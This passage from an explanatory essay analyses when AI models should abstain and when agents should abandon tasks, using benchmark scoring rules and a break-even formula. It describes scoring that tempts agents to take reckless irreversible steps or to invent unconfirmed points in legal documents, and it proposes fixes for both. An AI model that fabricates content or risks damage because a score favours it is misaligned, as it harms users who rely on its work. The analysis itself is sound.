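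An assistant that can search the web can also treat "I don't know" as a signal to run a search, without showing the abstention to the user. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but rarely bluff, may suit systems that pass difficult questions to outside tools. A model that confidently states a wrong answer never triggers the search. For factual questions, this is probably the best reply to Xing, though it doesn't help with questions that no search can settle.

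Peñas and Rodrigo made the opposite commercial argument in 2011. They wrote that a search engine introducing a new kind of result should sometimes hold it back to preserve users' confidence, and that showing the wrong advertisement harms the business more than showing none. A company could find out which effect is stronger for chatbots by giving randomly chosen users assistants with different thresholds for answering and comparing how many still use them months later, when some will have discovered errors.

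Xing also objects that deciding whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, and would still do so even if chips and energy became cheaper. This is true of methods that sample several answers and compare them, like the consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' journal experiment, which doubles the computation. It applies less to a model that has learned in training when to abstain, because that model writes only one reply, and "I don't know" is usually shorter than an answer.

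### When an agent should stop

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or changing records in a company's software. An agent abstains by stopping the task and saying it can't be done.

Two of Artificial Analysis' tests give agents a tool for abandoning a task. In AA-Briefcase, agents work on business projects with thousands of source files and can take up to 500 turns per task. An agent can end by submitting its files or by abandoning the task with a short reason. The prompt allows abandonment only when the task is impossible, for instance because a necessary file is missing, and forbids using it "to escape difficulty". In GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, abandoning a task signals that the model doesn't believe it can complete it. That would include tasks that are possible but too hard for the model.

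The distinction matters because the break-even rule applies equally to impossible tasks and to tasks just beyond the agent's ability. An agent with a 5% chance of success may do best to stop in either case. AA-Briefcase scores the submitted files, so an agent that submits nothing presumably gets no credit. Only the instruction, not the score, gives the agent a reason to abandon an impossible task.

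Most of the company's coding and science tests are even stricter. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent passes a task only if its work passes every check, so an agent that stops and admits it can't finish gets the same score as one that submits broken work.

AutomationBench-AA comes closer to rewarding a well-timed stop. Its 657 tasks take place in simulated business software, such as email and customer records. Each task has objectives the agent must achieve and guardrails it must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores 0. Otherwise, it scores the share of objectives it has achieved.

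Suppose an agent has achieved 60% of the objectives, and continuing would achieve the rest unless it broke a guardrail, which would reduce its score to 0. If the chance of breaking a guardrail is g, continuing scores 1 − g on average and stopping scores 0.6, so the agent should stop when g is above 40%. The score for work already done acts as an abstention credit. At the start of a task that credit is 0, so declining the task scores no better than breaking a guardrail, and the agent loses nothing by taking a reckless step.

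A real company would see a large difference between an untouched customer database and a damaged one. To reflect this, a grader could give a credit c for stopping before any harm is done and subtract d points for damage. If p is the chance of completing the task and g the chance of causing damage without completing it, continuing pays only when

p − g × d > c

With a 50% chance of success, a 10% chance of damage and c = 0.2, the agent should continue if damage carries no extra penalty, since 0.5 is more than 0.2. If damage carries a 5-point penalty, continuing earns 0 on average, so the agent should stop. It should make this comparison before each step that it can't undo.

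Long documents raise a similar problem. Harvey LAB-AA, which tests agents on 120 pieces of legal work, gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. An agent that can't confirm a point does better to leave it out or say that it is unconfirmed, as long as the point isn't required. If it is required, the document fails in both cases, while an invented version might go unnoticed. Partial credit for admitting the gap would remove this incentive to invent.
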